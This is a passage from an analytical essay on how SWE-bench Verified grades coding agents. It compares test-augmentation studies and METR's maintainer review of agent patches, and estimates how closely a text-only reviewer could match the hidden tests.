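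The 30 leading submissions had 11,041 passing patches between them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these (19.8%), across 251 tasks. The top submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. UTBoost, an earlier method for adding tests, had rejected only 105 of the same patches.

Yu and colleagues call the rejected patches semantically incorrect, but this is less clear in their motivating example, django-10973. The issue is a request for Django to pass a PostgreSQL password to another program through an environment variable. The reference fix converts the password to a string first, and 25 agents' patches don't. Those patches work for ordinary passwords but fail a new test in which the password isn't a string. Python requires environment variables to be strings, but the issue, at least as summarised in the paper, doesn't cover whether Django should accept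 a password that someone entered as a number. A reviewer with the repository could check whether the old code accepted numeric passwords.

The researchers knew that their tests might demand details of the reference fix, so they told the model to avoid exact error messages and unnecessary ordering. Their example of a test that demands such details comes from astropy-13033, whose original test requires one particular sentence. They also inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and corrected the tests for 53 tasks (10.6%) that were too closely fitted to the reference fix.

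Leaving those 53 tasks out reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683 (15.2%), so the corrected tests for those tasks must account for the other 501. If passing patches were spread evenly over the tasks, the rejection rate would be about 43% on the corrected tasks and 17% on the rest. Agents may make more mistakes on the corrected tasks, or some of the corrected tests may still require details that the issue leaves open.

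The procedure makes the second explanation plausible. When a new test fails on the reference fix, the model is prompted to "adjust the inputs or expected outputs" until the tests are stable and correct, so the reference fix in effect determines what the tests expect. The faulty patches have the same problem. Three language models vote on whether each patch is equivalent to the reference fix, and if they decide it isn't, another step generates a test to reject it. But a patch can behave differently from the reference fix and still be a reasonable answer to the issue. A patch for matplotlib-25311 that left the canvas as `None` would probably count as faulty, although Wang, Pradel and Liu couldn't say whether it was.

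The published prompt includes a partial safeguard. If a patch changes a parameter's value, the voting models must check whether the issue specifies that value, and treat the change as irrelevant if it doesn't. The prompt has no similar rule for return values or unusual inputs.

Stronger tests shrink *P*, the set of patches that pass. This is an improvement when the removed patches are outside *A*, the set of reasonable patches, but removing members of *A* turns a previously harmless gap in the issue description into an unfair failure. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* makes the same general point, that additional tests can expose missed faults but also reject valid alternatives.

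Yu and colleagues also classified the errors in 100 of the rejected patches. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, and put the other 18 in smaller groups. They had no category for patches that the issue permits or that a reader can't judge. Wang, Pradel and Liu had categories for both, which held 55 of their 77 patches. The two samples differ, and many of the 100 patches are surely wrong, but 19.8% is better read as the share of passing patches that differ from the reference fix in some way the new tests detect than as the share that fail to do what the issue asks. PatchDiff's 11.0% is a safer estimate of that failure rate, although it comes from older agents.

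### Patches that maintainers would not merge

Maintainers can settle many questions that outside researchers can't. For a study published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks in Verified. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Counts in an appendix imply that 265 of the patches had passed the hidden tests.

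The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in a copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue. They couldn't run the tests, though METR told them the patches had passed an automated grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because the agents hadn't been told to write any. For each patch, the maintainer decided whether to merge it or request changes, gave the main reason, and estimated how far it had progressed towards being mergeable.

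METR included 47 of the original human fixes among the patches the maintainers reviewed, without identifying them. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these, although the projects had merged all 47. Changing standards or the unusual setting probably explain some of the gap. Differences of opinion must explain some of it too, since the maintainers judged the human fixes to be 90% of the way to mergeable on average. So even a maintainer's verdict on a single patch is noisy, and a rejection doesn't prove that the patch gets the behaviour wrong.

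Agents' patches did considerably worse. Across the five models, the share of tasks with a patch that a maintainer would merge was 34.9 percentage points below the share with a patch that passed the tests. Since 265 of about 475 attempts passed, maintainers would merge a little under two in five of the passing patches. After adjusting for the 68% merge rate on human fixes, METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' passing patches. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as human contributors normally can, and METR doesn't present the result as a limit on what agents can do.

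For the question of what the task text settles, the reasons matter more than the total. METR used three main categories:

- Core functionality, where the patch doesn't resolve the issue or has bugs.
- Damage to other code, where the patch causes breakages elsewhere.
- Code quality, where the patch is verbose, for example, or doesn't follow the project's standards.

Functional faults are evidence of weak tests, but complaints about quality usually concern requirements that are in neither the issue nor the tests. Some of these requirements are in a contributor guide or visible in neighbouring code, and others are only a maintainer's preference. A capable agent could meet many of these requirements by studying the repository, so a rejection for quality doesn't show that the issue was unclear about behaviour. METR's 2025 study divided quality standards more finely, with separate categories for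 test coverage, documentation and formatting.

METR gives the share of each reason for rejection only in a chart, and commentators have emphasised different reasons. The Decoder stressed that many rejected patches did not fix the underlying problem. Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul, quoted in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), observed that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code, and thought that verdicts on style depended on the maintainer's opinion. The mix of reasons also changed between models. According to METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor but also had more functional faults among its passing patches, while the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

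The maintainers' progress estimates suggest that about a third of the gap comes from patches that needed only a little more work. The gap shrinks from 34.9 to 23.8 points if a patch counts as a success when the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The rest of the gap comes from patches that maintainers thought had larger problems, which could include serious quality problems as well as functional ones.

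The gap also varied between projects. After the adjustment for human fixes, it was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest and Sphinx had one reviewer each, so it is impossible to separate those projects' standards from their reviewers' strictness.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the hidden tests, covering 27 issues. They found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This is the best direct evidence against the view that unfair tests are common in Verified, because the maintainers knew the projects and had no stake in the benchmark. But the sample is small, and the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. METR (2026) notes in a footnote that the patches came from a pilot and a later check and were not randomly selected.

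The maintainers' high standards would also tend to hide unfair failures. They merged fewer than two in five of the patches that passed, so they would usually have rejected a failed patch even if it was as good as a typical passing one. At that rate, one merge in 27 is about what we would expect if 10% of the failed patches were as good as the passing ones.

### How closely a text-only reviewer could match the tests

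No reviewer, however skilled, can consistently agree with a hidden test that requires something the text leaves open. This is a problem for benchmark designers who hope to replace hidden tests with a human or automated reviewer who reads the issue and the repository, because they would naturally check the reviewer's verdicts against those tests.

Suppose two patches for astropy-13033 both report the missing columns clearly, but only one happens to use the sentence that the test requires. Nothing in the issue favours that wording, so a reviewer has no basis for treating the patches differently. They must accept both or reject both, and either way their decision on one patch will differ from the test result.

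Figures from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* allow a rough estimate of how often this would happen. Its judges flagged 117 of Verified's 500 tasks as having overspecified tests. An average submission among the top 30 resolves 31% of these, or about 36. About 45 more of its patches fail the original tests but would pass the loosened ones. The estimate assumes that the patches in both groups do everything the text asks and that only a detail the text leaves open decides which of them pass the original tests. It also assumes that the reviewer correctly rejects the remaining 36 or so, which either fail the loosened tests too or belong to tasks that have none.

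If the reviewer accepts a share *q* of the 81 patches in the two groups without knowing which detail the tests require, the expected number of disagreements with the tests is 45*q* + 36(1 − *q*). Accepting them all gives 45 disagreements in 500 tasks (9%), rejecting them all gives 36 (7%), and choosing at random gives something in between. So even a reviewer who made no other mistakes would agree with the tests on only 91% to 93% of tasks.

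The 45 is an upper bound. The earlier correction for wrong patches that passed looser tests reduced it to about 24. A good reviewer would reject the other 21, as the tests did.

| Patches that fail only because of an open detail | Disagreements if the reviewer accepts | Disagreements if the reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 (9%) | 36 (7%) |
| 24 | 24 (5%) | 36 (7%) |

The judges did not see the repository, so a reviewer who did could settle some of the details they called open. A reviewer could also guess the original developer's choice, either because most developers would make it or because the reviewer is a language model and the fix was in its training data. That would raise agreement with the tests without making the text clearer. But the judges may have missed some unfair tests, which would lower the ceiling.

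The calculation also assumes that the reviewer agrees with the tests on all other tasks, but a good reviewer would not. An average top-30 submission resolves about 370 tasks. If 11% of passing patches are wrong, as Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate, a careful reviewer would reject about 40 patches that the tests accept. Some of these patches may be for flagged tasks, so the two counts can't simply be added, but weak tests could cause about as many disagreements as overspecified ones.

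The ceiling also depends on which model's patches are under review. Claude Mythos 5 fails about 22 tasks in Verified on an average run, so a reviewer who approved all its patches without reading them would disagree with the tests on only 4% of tasks. High agreement with the tests is therefore weak evidence of good judgement when nearly all the patches pass.

All these figures limit how well a reviewer can match the tests, not what the requester wanted. Under the first row's assumption, a reviewer matches the tests best by rejecting every patch in the two groups, which means rejecting 81 patches that do what the issue asks. The person who reported the astropy problem wanted an error that names the missing columns. Either patch would give that person a working fix, but a reviewer who accepted both would score no better against the tests than one who rejected both.
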